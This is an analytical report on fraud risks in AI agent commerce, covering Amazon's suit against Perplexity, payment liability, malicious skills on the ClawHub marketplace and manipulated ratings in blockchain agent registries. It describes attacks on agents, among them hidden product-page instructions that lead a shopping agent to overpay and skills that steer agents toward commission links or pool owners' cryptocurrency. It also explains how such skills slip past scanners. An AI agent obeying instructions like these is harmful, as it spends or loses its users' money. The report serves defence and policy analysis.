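None of these signatures shows that the agent is behaving well. A dishonest seller can hide instructions to agents in the text of a product page. If the agent follows them and pays $119 for shoes that other stores sell for $80, the purchase is still within the customer's limit and every signature is still valid. A thief who takes over the account a customer holds with the agent's operator can also send properly signed requests.

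A request signature identifies the operator, which may serve millions of customers. If a store bans the operator after ten frauds, it also loses all the operator's honest customers. If it doesn't, the fraudsters continue to benefit from the operator's good reputation. The operator is better able to act because it can see which customer gave each instruction and close that customer's account.

Operators will sign requests only if doing so gets their agents better treatment. Bulk email senders adopted authentication because Google and Yahoo could otherwise refuse their mail. A shopping agent that identifies itself may instead be easier to block, which was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

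### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that Amazon could have used to recognise and block it. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

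Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that to protect its customers' data it needed to know which visitors were agents. Perplexity replied that Comet stores passwords only on the user's device and that Amazon really wanted to keep showing people ads and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon disputed this and said Perplexity's assistant would lead to a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

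The legal question was whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent use a site whose owner objects. The Ninth Circuit appeals court had earlier held a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case in March 2026 when she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

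On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned it. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges reasoned that this means a person, whereas the assistant is a tool. They concluded that the user had accessed the store, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The digital-rights group EFF had made the same argument to the court. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

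The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

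On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the judges. This could matter because the ruling depended on how Comet, Perplexity's servers and Amazon's servers communicated.

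Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a new personal agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. The August ruling may protect Meta less than it protected Perplexity. Muse runs in Meta's cloud (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026), so Amazon could argue that Meta's own machines access its store.

### Security or market position

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency among its reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon says the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both statements about passwords may be true, since Meta's storage system can hold a password that the AI model never sees. Amazon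 would still have reason to worry about someone breaking into that system.

Amazon could also lose advertising revenue, because an agent can ignore sponsored products. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue. If agents removed the audience for a tenth of those ads, Amazon could lose nearly $7 billion a year. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. In August 2025 it asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to keep their bots off much of its site.

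One test of Amazon's motives is whether it would admit an agent that signed its requests, protected passwords and carried the customer's permission for each purchase. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's letter left room for Perplexity to continue if it was open about what Comet was doing. But according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms limit agents to the public parts of the site even if they identify themselves. Such an agent could compare prices but not sign in or buy anything. Security is a good reason to demand identification, but it doesn't explain why Amazon would stop every agent that complies from signing in and buying.

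Amazon argues more generally that any business should be free to refuse outside shopping services. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has not always met this standard itself. In early 2026, some independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for its own buying feature without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

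In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman saw problems whether or not the law lets websites exclude agents. Websites need the power to exclude hostile visitors, but they will also use it more widely than necessary. If they can exclude agents through their terms of service, ordinary people could break a contract by sending an assistant to a site whose terms they have never read.

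A store with no advertising business has less to gain from keeping agents out, because it earns the same margin whether a person or an agent places the order. Its main financial risk from agents is fraudulent payment.

### Chargebacks

American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. When a cardholder disputes a payment that a thief made online, the cardholder's bank refunds it and recovers the money from the store's bank, in a process called a chargeback. The store usually bears the loss, but if the cardholder's bank confirmed the buyer's identity during the purchase, for example with a code sent to a phone, the cardholder's bank usually bears it instead.

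Who bears the loss from fraud affects which purchases go through. Suppose a store pays $40 for an item and sells it for $50. An honest sale earns the store $10, while a fraudulent one costs it $55, which is the item plus a $15 chargeback fee. In the ban condition from the Meta case, B is $10 and H is $55, so the store should refuse a purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds 10/65, or about 15%. If the bank bears the loss instead, the store has no reason to refuse anyone. But a bank that earns $1 on the payment and could lose $50 should refuse when the chance exceeds about 2%. The store could therefore accept a purchase from a slightly suspicious agent and the bank could still decline the payment.

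Liability rules have affected fraud prevention before. The security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in 2006 that American banks had to refund a disputed cash withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove that the bank was wrong. Because British banks knew that most complaints would fail, they became careless, which led to a wave of fraud.

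In October 2015 American card networks began charging losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side, the store or the bank, had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at stores that had installed chip readers. Part of the fraud moved online, where chips gave no protection. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, but remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

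### The UK's refund rule

Chargebacks do not cover bank transfers, so fraudsters often persuade victims to send money that way. Until 2024, refunds for British victims depended largely on a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment companies to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from a refund.

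The equal split gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts held by fraudsters or their money mules. Under the old system, the victim's bank usually paid the refunds, although it could see much less of what happened to the money than the receiving bank could.

The rule seems to have helped victims get their money back. In its first nine months, victims recovered about 88% of the money lost in cases it covered, according to the regulator. In 2023, victims of this kind of fraud had recovered 62% of their losses, according to the banking trade group UK Finance, though that figure also includes cases the rule would not cover.

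The evidence that the rule prevents fraud is weaker. UK Finance counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule applied only to the last 12 weeks of that year. Banks knew it was coming and may have prepared early. In the first half of 2025, cases fell 8% from a year earlier, but total losses rose 12%. Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds than large ones, or fraudsters may have turned to richer victims. Without a comparable country that kept the old system, we cannot tell from these totals what the rule changed.

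### Who pays for an agent's purchase

Almost every American state has a law that lets software form a binding contract even if no person reviews it, so a store can usually hold customers to orders their agents place. The rules on payments are less clear.

| What goes wrong | What existing rules offer | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card through an agent | The cardholder can dispute the payment as unauthorised | Whether the agent's operator should share the loss |
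| The customer's own agent buys the wrong thing | The store may accept a return | Whether the customer can dispute a payment that went beyond their instructions |
| A fake store deceives the agent | A card customer can dispute goods that never arrive | Whether the UK refund rule applies if the fraudster deceived only the software |

When an agent buys the wrong thing, liability is hard to assign because the customer gave the agent access. Under American debit card rules, if a customer hands a card to another person who then spends too much, the payment generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Regulators wrote this rule with people in mind. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's assistant a tool under a different law, but if courts took the same view of payments, they might treat an agent's mistake as the customer's own.

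Banks have reason to want clearer rules because they often have to refund customers before anyone knows who was at fault. In September 2026, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

AP2's mandates would give banks and stores better evidence in a dispute, but they do not determine who pays. If a customer signed a limit of $120 and the agent spent $200, the mandate shows that the customer did not approve the purchase. But if the agent spent $119 on worthless shoes, a bank could use the same mandate against the customer by arguing that a valid signature proves consent. British banks used to argue similarly that if someone had entered the correct PIN at a cash machine, the customer must have been responsible.

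## Malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace

An agent can spend money badly while staying within the limits its owner has signed. Its owner can also unknowingly give it harmful instructions by installing a skill that a stranger wrote. In early 2026, fraudsters exploited this on a large scale in ClawHub, the skill marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw.

OpenClaw, originally named Clawdbot, runs on the user's own computer. It can run commands, change files and use the internet. Unless the user restricts it, a mistake or an attack can affect almost everything on the machine, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026). Many users also connect it to their email, calendars and messages. Skills give the agent instructions for using this access.

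### The first campaign

Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the CERT at Antiy, a Chinese antivirus company. The first malicious skill Antiy found dated from 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day. It had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from one campaign (Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026)). These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and other popular add-ons, and 29 of them used variations on ClawHub's name. They came with long, professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT thought AI had probably written. According to it, the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program from another website.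 That program was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

The other six skills used different methods. Two contained otherwise working code that hid a way for the attacker to control the computer. Another was disguised as a weather tool and copied the file where OpenClaw kept its keys to paid AI services.

The campaign was cheap to run. Criminals could rent the malware it used on Macs for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. On 5 February, 60 malicious skills from one publisher were still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. A fraudster who paid $1,000 and got only those downloads would have to earn an average of 7 cents from each to cover the rent. Some downloads probably came from researchers and crawlers, and nobody has published what the thieves earned.

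In the profit condition, c was close to zero because the fraudster could upload the same skill again under another name. A ban added little to F because a replacement account was free and required only a week's wait.

### Three counts of malicious skills

Later reports gave much higher totals than Koi's first one.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
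| Koi | 1 February | 341 | An audit of all 2,857 skills then listed |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Every package ever published, including those ClawHub had removed |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Koi's running total as the store grew to over 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT counted the most malicious skills, mainly because it searched ClawHub's history, even though its count came 11 days before Koi's update. The two companies may also have judged some skills differently.

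Antiy CERT traced the 1,184 malicious packages it found to 12 accounts, and one person could have held several of those accounts. Two of the accounts had published 1,067 of the packages, or 90%. The totals therefore mostly measure how many copies a few people uploaded.

### Why written instructions are hard to scan

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, examined one of the campaign's skills, which claimed to provide data from Yahoo Finance. None of the antivirus programs flagged it. They mainly look for harmful files, and this skill contained almost no code. It only told people to download the harmful file from another website.

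VirusTotal recognised the skill as malicious by having a language model read its instructions. But honest skills also tell users to install other programs, run commands and supply passwords or access keys. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *MalSkillBench* that malicious skills usually differ in asking for things their stated task doesn't justify. For example, a skill that summarises email has to send the contents of messages somewhere, but a weather tool has no reason to.

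Existing defences against hidden instructions don't help much against malicious skills. They typically separate the user's instructions, which the agent should follow, from outside text such as web pages, which it should only read. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that this separation fails for skills, because a skill is outside text that the agent is supposed to follow.

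### ClawHub's response

ClawHub's operators removed many of the malicious skills within days and let users report others. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three different users reported. This rule works quickly and costs almost nothing to run, but anyone with three accounts could use it to hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every new skill and rescan existing ones daily. ClawHub would approve skills that VirusTotal found harmless, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block malicious ones. OpenClaw said that a clean scan did not prove a skill was safe.

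By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the scanners' results on 67,453 skills. An automated reviewer called ClawScan, which almost always used the language model GPT-5.5, classified each skill using these results and other information. It labeled 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

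| | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Known malware and links with a bad reputation | Dangerous patterns in code and text | Risky instructions and excessive access |
| Share of all skills flagged | 7.7% | 6.6% | 48.7% |
| Flagged among the 206 judged malicious | 150 | 26 | 14 |

Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three scanners. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. If the scanners had flagged skills independently, each at its own rate, all three would have agreed on about 167 by chance, so they agreed more often than chance would predict.

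The 81.9% figure overstates the disagreement among the scanners. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the store and produced 91% of the flags that no other scanner shared. Its flags mark risks that users should know about, such as broad access to files, and don't imply that the publisher did anything wrong.

Even so, no simple rule for combining the scanners would have worked. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would have removed 53% of the store and still missed 50 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious. Requiring flags from both VirusTotal and SkillSpector would have caught at most 14 of those 206.

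Koc and the other authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They attribute the disagreement to the scanners examining different things, not to a deficiency in any of them. The data fit that explanation, but also fit scanners making many unrelated mistakes. People would have to check a sample of the skills to tell which explanation is right, and the published verdicts are all automated. ClawScan also received the scanners' results before reaching its verdicts, so its agreement with VirusTotal doesn't independently confirm that VirusTotal was right. This doesn't affect the overlap figures, which don't depend on ClawScan's verdicts.

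### How many flags would be correct

To measure accuracy, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills. They collected 703 from real marketplaces and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model, keeping only skills that showed evidence of the intended harmful behaviour when run on an isolated computer. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, all of which had passed its security screening.

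The table shows five of the 12 scanner configurations tested. The last column applies the precision formula to a store where 0.3% of skills are malicious, the share that ClawScan found on ClawHub.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | About 1% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | Under 1% |
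| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | Under 2% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | About 4% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | About 40% |

For VirusTotal the calculation is

(0.003 × 0.216) / (0.003 × 0.216 + 0.997 × 0.001) ≈ 0.4

In a store of ClawHub's size, VirusTotal would catch about 44 of the 206 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 67 harmless ones. Sentry's scanner would catch about 203 but wrongly flag nearly 16,000.

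These estimates assume that ClawScan's count of malicious skills is about right. Some of the 206 may not have been meant to harm the people who installed them. For example, ClawScan judged one skill malicious because it promoted ways for users to get around websites' bot detection.

The estimates also assume that real malicious skills resemble the ones in the benchmark, but a language model generated most of those. On the 703 real malicious skills, VirusTotal caught 87.9% and Snyk 77.2%. At those rates, about 73% of VirusTotal's flags and 10% of Snyk's would be correct. But two accounts had published 81% of the real skills, so the higher rates largely reflect success against a few known campaigns. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly. Antivirus companies had also had time to learn from the early attacks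 (Antiy CERT, for example, updated its software to recognise them), so VirusTotal would probably do worse against a new campaign.

The most doubtful assumption is that ordinary harmless skills resemble the 4,000 in the benchmark. Those skills had passed a screening that included VirusTotal, so the test probably understates how often VirusTotal flags harmless skills. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four of the 4,000, and a count that small is consistent with a true average of one to ten per 4,000. That range alone would put the share of correct flags between 20% and 70%.

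ClawHub's own records suggest that a much lower share of flagged skills are malicious. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged there, ClawScan judged only 150 (2.9%) malicious. It judged another 3,228 suspicious, which means that someone should review them before trusting them. The benchmark may also have used a stricter definition of a VirusTotal flag than ClawHub did. The 40% estimate is therefore better treated as what VirusTotal might achieve under favourable conditions than as a measurement of its performance on ClawHub.

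The accuracy of a scanner's flags depends as much on the share of malicious skills in the store as on the scanner. When Koi did its first audit, about 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. At the benchmark's error rates, about two-thirds of Snyk's flags would have been correct then, compared with 4% at the end of May. A scanner can therefore look reliable during an attack and produce mostly false alarms after the store has removed the obvious fraud.

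### What might improve detection

Scanners could compare flagged skills with the software projects around them, as Holzbauer and colleagues did at a cost of about one cent per skill. They left ClawHub out of this comparison because its skills are not linked to projects on GitHub. ClawHub hosts its own copies of skills, which protects users from takeovers of abandoned projects but removes the context that the check relies on.

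A store could also add more scanners. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, compared four scanners' reports on 386 skills listed in public marketplaces, sorting the findings by how each attack would work, for example by running code or misusing permissions. In 79.9% of cases, only one scanner reported the problem. In a test of three scanners on 317 known malicious skills from MalSkillBench, the figure was 82.4%.

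Part of this disagreement comes from scanners labeling the same problem differently. Two scanners flagged the same command in a fake cryptocurrency wallet skill, but one reported an unsafe dependency and the other reported remote code. A marketplace that counted these as separate problems would overstate what the second scanner added. Gao and colleagues found that two well-chosen scanners supplied more than 90% of all findings in each group. They did not check whether the findings were correct, so their results can't show whether a third scanner would catch more fraud or only produce more false alarms.

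Etteib and colleagues had more success by giving a language model less to read. Their method first uses a small model to find the passages most likely to influence an agent. It ranks them by attention, a set of numbers inside a language model that reflects how much each part of a text affects what the model does next. A larger model then checks only the top-ranked passages for malicious content. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the ten highest-ranked passages included the harmful one in 95% of cases.

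The researchers then scanned about 134,000 skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and a third marketplace, LobeHub. They set a high threshold for flagging a skill because people were going to check every flag. Of the 359 flagged skills they reviewed by hand, they confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious. Of those, 82 posed as ordinary tools, and most of the 82 had escaped the existing scanners the researchers tried. This is much better evidence than a laboratory score, because the skills were live and people checked the flags. However, it does not show how many malicious skills the method missed, and the method looks mainly for harmful instructions, not harmful code.

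A list of 359 skills is short enough for people to review. ClawScan flagged 25,504 skills as suspicious. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about two years of full-time work.

### Skills that got past the scanners

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two delivered password-stealing malware using the same fake requirement as the first campaign, more than three months after Koi had described it. The malware and the server behind it were new. A third skill exploited limits on what scanners inspect.

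The remaining two skills made money without installing malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher a commission. The skill fetched the list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time someone used it, so the publisher could change the recommendations. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new digital coin. The skill's operator would buy the coin first at the lowest price and could sell once outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

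OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so its findings show that the screening had gaps but not how large they were. Palo Alto Networks also sells products that protect against malicious skills, including Koi's.

The financial adviser skill illustrates a weakness in any review before publication. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in June in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed a web page that the skill linked to. ClawHub's daily rescans would miss such a change unless the scanner also followed the links, because the skill itself would be the same.

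Criminals have also altered skills after people started to trust them. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that stole passwords and keys. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. As on ClawHub, the number of downloads does not measure how many people lost anything.

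A malicious skill can remain available after its original publisher is removed. Since July, an attacker has published fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. These versions install a password stealer on Windows computers. The attacker's first account is gone, but on 26 November the security company AIR still found the malware in 487 public code repositories, 413 of which were copies of other repositories (ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026)). One of the malicious skills was still listed on Skills.sh, where it had passed three security scans.

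### Who bears the cost of vetting

ClawHub's screening was much stricter by late 2026 than when the first campaign began. In June, ClawHub started working with NVIDIA to scan and document every skill. Gao and colleagues describe a pre-publication review that combines all three scanners. As of the end of May, ClawHub had proposed but not yet introduced digital signatures, which would let users confirm that a skill had not changed since its review.

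Automated checks are cheap even for a very large store. Skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million skills in October. At about one cent each, checking all of them against their surrounding projects would cost around $13,000. In its announcement about VirusTotal, OpenClaw does not say who pays for the scans. Google and NVIDIA have reasons to provide scans cheaply or for free, since scanning a fast-growing store helps them improve and promote their products.

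Security companies have done much of the work of finding malicious skills, and they benefit from the publicity. Koi used its first report to introduce a free scanner and advertise its paid service. These investigations have exposed a lot of fraud at little apparent cost to ClawHub, but the companies choose what to investigate and have no obligation to continue.

False alarms harm honest publishers. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers published a skill for controlling a Roku television device, and ClawScan marked it suspicious. Koc and colleagues considered the skill genuine, but its description did not make clear all the ways it could accept commands. The warning was therefore reasonable, though a user might have taken it as a sign of fraud. When the scans began, OpenClaw told publishers who thought a flag was wrong to email its security team for a review.

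Users bear most of the remaining risk. ClawHub blocks skills that it judges malicious, but as of May it had also judged more than a third of the store suspicious. Under the policy it announced in February, suspicious skills stay available with a warning, and users decide whether to install them. OpenClaw advised users to check what access each skill requests and to start with publishers they trust. People who install a skill to save time may not do this, and if they choose badly, they lose their passwords or money.

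## Ratings and payments in open blockchain agent markets

ClawHub's operators can delete a skill or ban its publisher. In some markets for whole agents, nobody has that power, because the list of agents and their ratings sits on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single company controls. Buyers there have to decide for themselves whom to trust. They can look at an agent's ratings and at what other people have paid it.

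### How ERC-8004 and x402 work

The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 sets up three registries on each blockchain that uses it:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and records who owns it. It also holds a link to a file, stored elsewhere, in which the owner describes the agent and lists its services.
- The reputation registry holds scores. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and the operators the owner has authorised. Reviewers choose the number and up to two labels for what it measures, such as "quality" or "uptime".
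- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. It was not yet running on any of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied when they finished collecting data in May 2026.

An owner can sell an agent's identity, and its ratings go with it. A fraudster may therefore be able to buy a good record instead of earning one.

ERC-8004 does not handle payments, but agents can use x402 for those. If an agent buys a weather forecast, for example, the process works as follows:

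1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the code 402, which means "payment required", and states its terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation and sends the request again with the authorisation attached. The authorisation names the payer, the recipient and the amount. It also has an expiry time and a one-time number, so nobody can use it twice.
4. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain, which moves the money. The server supplies the forecast in return.

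Most of these payments use USDC, a dollar-backed coin that the company Circle issues. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that the median payment was one cent.

A buyer who receives a useless forecast cannot ask a bank for a chargeback. Some markets offer escrow, in which a program on the blockchain holds the money until an evaluator approves the work. But Ramji and colleagues point out that evaluators' fees and minimum amounts, which can be as high as $1, make escrow impractical for a one-cent purchase. Buyers of cheap services therefore depend heavily on a seller's reputation.

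### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
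| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues checked whether an agent's file listed a service but not whether the service worked, so the share of working agents may be lower than the table suggests. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered agents at more than 550,000 by October.

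The scores are hard to compare because reviewers use different scales. A 5 might be a perfect score out of 5 or a terrible one out of 100, and some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry can calculate a plain average of these numbers, which makes manipulation easy. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single score of

x = (n + 1)·t − n·m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the registry accepts numbers far larger than that.

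Capping scores at 100 would prevent this but would not make manipulation expensive, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs only four scores of 100 to reach an average of 90. The median agent in the study needed one. A reviewer pays only the blockchain's transaction fee for each rating, so the median cost of manipulation is one transaction fee.

The gain from manipulating ratings is less clear. ERC-8004 warns against averaging everyone's ratings, and software that requests an average has to specify which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether manipulated scores led anyone to lose money. They compared the cost of a rating on Base with the payments that agents there had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median amount received was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating. That amount is an agent's total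 earnings, so it does not show how much extra income a fake rating would bring.

### How reviewers were flagged

A new blockchain wallet needs coins to pay its first transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent coins to each reviewer's wallet, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

Some of the groups behaved suspiciously. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

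But people can share a source of funds without knowing each other. If 500 strangers withdraw coins from a cryptocurrency exchange to new wallets, and the exchange pays them all from one wallet, the method would treat them as a single group. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funding sources, but they do not mention excluding exchanges. A company that gives its new users their first coins could cause the same mistake.

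The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. The 80 wallets on Base received their coins through a smart contract, so the basic rule would not have linked them. The researchers found the group by tracing who had operated the contract.

Even when one party controls several reviewers, it may not be selling praise. A company might use many wallets to test automatically whether agents respond. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated nearly all of the rated agents that had no registration file, and there is little reason to buy praise for an agent that offers nothing. On BNB Smart Chain, among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9 points. The evidence of bought praise is stronger on Ethereum, where flagged ratings raised the scores of agents with a valid file and a listed service by a median of 16 points.

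The 59% to 91% of reviewers who were flagged share a source of funds, which does not by itself show that they are fraudsters. Checking the sources against lists of known exchange wallets would show how many of the links are innocent. Even so, a buyer should count multiple ratings from one tester only once.

At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Nobody verifies the proofs that reviewers attach. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base with a claimed payment, and the same share of those without any evidence.

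Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring a verified payment for each rating. That would help most against outsiders who want to ruin a competitor's score. But a seller who buys its own service through another wallet gets the money back, so a fake review would still cost it little more than the transaction fees.

### When a good reputation prevents cheating

Even honest ratings restrain an agent only if losing a good record would cost it more than it could gain by cheating. Gatta and colleagues compare the two for an agent that can cheat once and start afresh. In the simplest version, reputation changes so slowly that the agent's business stays the same from round to round. Staying honest is then worth

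h·v / (1 − β)

and cheating once is worth

s·v − k + β·W

Here v is the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent each round, h is the share it earns in fees, and s is the share it could steal. The cost of starting again is k, and W is the value of the fresh start. A dollar earned next round is worth β dollars today.

The table gives their simulation settings in dollars. The agent earns 6% in fees or can steal 70%, starting again costs $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business a round.

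| Value today of a dollar next round | Business per round | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | $100 | $60 | $25 |
| 90 cents | $1,000 | $600 | $655 |
| 95 cents | $100 | $120 | $31 |
| 95 cents | $1,000 | $1,200 | $661 |

A better reputation brings in more business, which makes both honesty and cheating more valuable. If a dollar earned next round is worth 90 cents now, each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the value of cheating. The agent therefore stays honest while it is small but cheats once its business exceeds about $446 a round. If a dollar earned next round is worth 95 cents now, each extra dollar of business adds $1.20 to the value of honesty, so the agent has more to lose by cheating as it grows.

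Gatta and colleagues link β to how often customers arrive, because frequent customers bring future income sooner. Reputation should therefore work better for an agent that does many small jobs than for one that occasionally handles a large sum. A buyer who entrusts an agent with much more money because of its high rating may tempt it to cheat.

A new identity is worth very little in this example because its business never grows. If an agent could win back its old business immediately, it could steal $700 every round and net $650 after the $50 reset cost, instead of earning $60. The low cost of fake ratings suggests that an agent can quickly rebuild its score, though buyers might not trust it.

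A stake makes cheating less attractive. Suppose the agent with $1,000 of business has to deposit 20% of that amount and loses the deposit if it cheats. If a dollar earned next round is worth 90 cents now, the deposit reduces the value of cheating from $655 to $455. The deposit also ties up $200 that the agent could have used elsewhere. If that costs the agent 3 cents per dollar each round, the value of honesty falls from $600 to $540. Honesty is now the better choice, but an honest agent gives up $6 of every $60 it earns in fees.

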